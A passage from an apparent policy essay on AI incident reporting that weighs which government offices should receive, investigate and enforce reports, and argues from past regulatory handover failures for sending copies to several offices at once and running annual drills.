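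A state legislature can't choose CISA or the European AI Office. Among the hosts that states have chosen, New York's regulator looks best for learning and enforcement because it can write rules and has its own funding. California's cybersecurity center would probably issue warnings faster.

### Dividing the work

Since no host is best at everything, a government could split the job, roughly as it is split in aviation. At the federal level, CISA could take in reports and send warnings, a board or NIST's center could investigate, and the Justice Department could handle enforcement.

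Every division of responsibility creates handovers, and many of the past failures happened at those handovers. The SEC's Boston office probably never sent Markopolos's first complaint to New York. The Office of Thrift Supervision withheld loan files from the agency that insured Washington Mutual's deposits. In Australia, the offshore safety regulator had no responsibility for the well that blew out at Montara. In the Cruise case, federal regulators had the full video the day after the crash, but California's DMV did not ask for it until a week later.

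Reports are more likely to be lost or delayed when they pass through a chain of offices. If there are three handovers and each works 90% of the time, about 73% of reports reach the last office (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each handover takes two days, the last office gets the report six days late. Sending copies to every office at once avoids both problems. If three offices each independently miss 10% of their copies, all three will miss the same report only once in 1,000 reports.

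Illinois comes close to this by having developers send each report to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General. This makes developers less candid, because the office that can sue them reads everything. A better compromise would be to send every report to the offices that warn and investigate, and to send the enforcer only reports of deaths, serious injuries or suspected concealment. The law would need to define concealment carefully. If the definition is too broad, developers will treat the investigators as enforcers. If it is too narrow, a company that leaves out the most important fact, as Cruise did, could avoid any penalty.

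The same incidents expose two more weak points in this design. For the stolen weights, CISA could easily send the report to the NSA, but the NSA's findings might be classified, in which case CISA could not put them in a public warning. The two agencies would have to agree in advance on what an unclassified version could contain. For the Philadelphia tip, CISA would call the police and the investigators would compare the tip with the visa applications, but perhaps nobody would check whether Anthropic's new monitoring worked. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan fixes and checking that they carry them out. In a divided system, the law has to give the job of checking to one named office.

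Drills would expose some of these failures before a real incident does. The federal practices already advise companies to rehearse detecting and reporting incidents. A government could also send an invented report through its own offices once a year and time how long they take to issue a warning. This would also give legislators a number, which incident work otherwise rarely produces.
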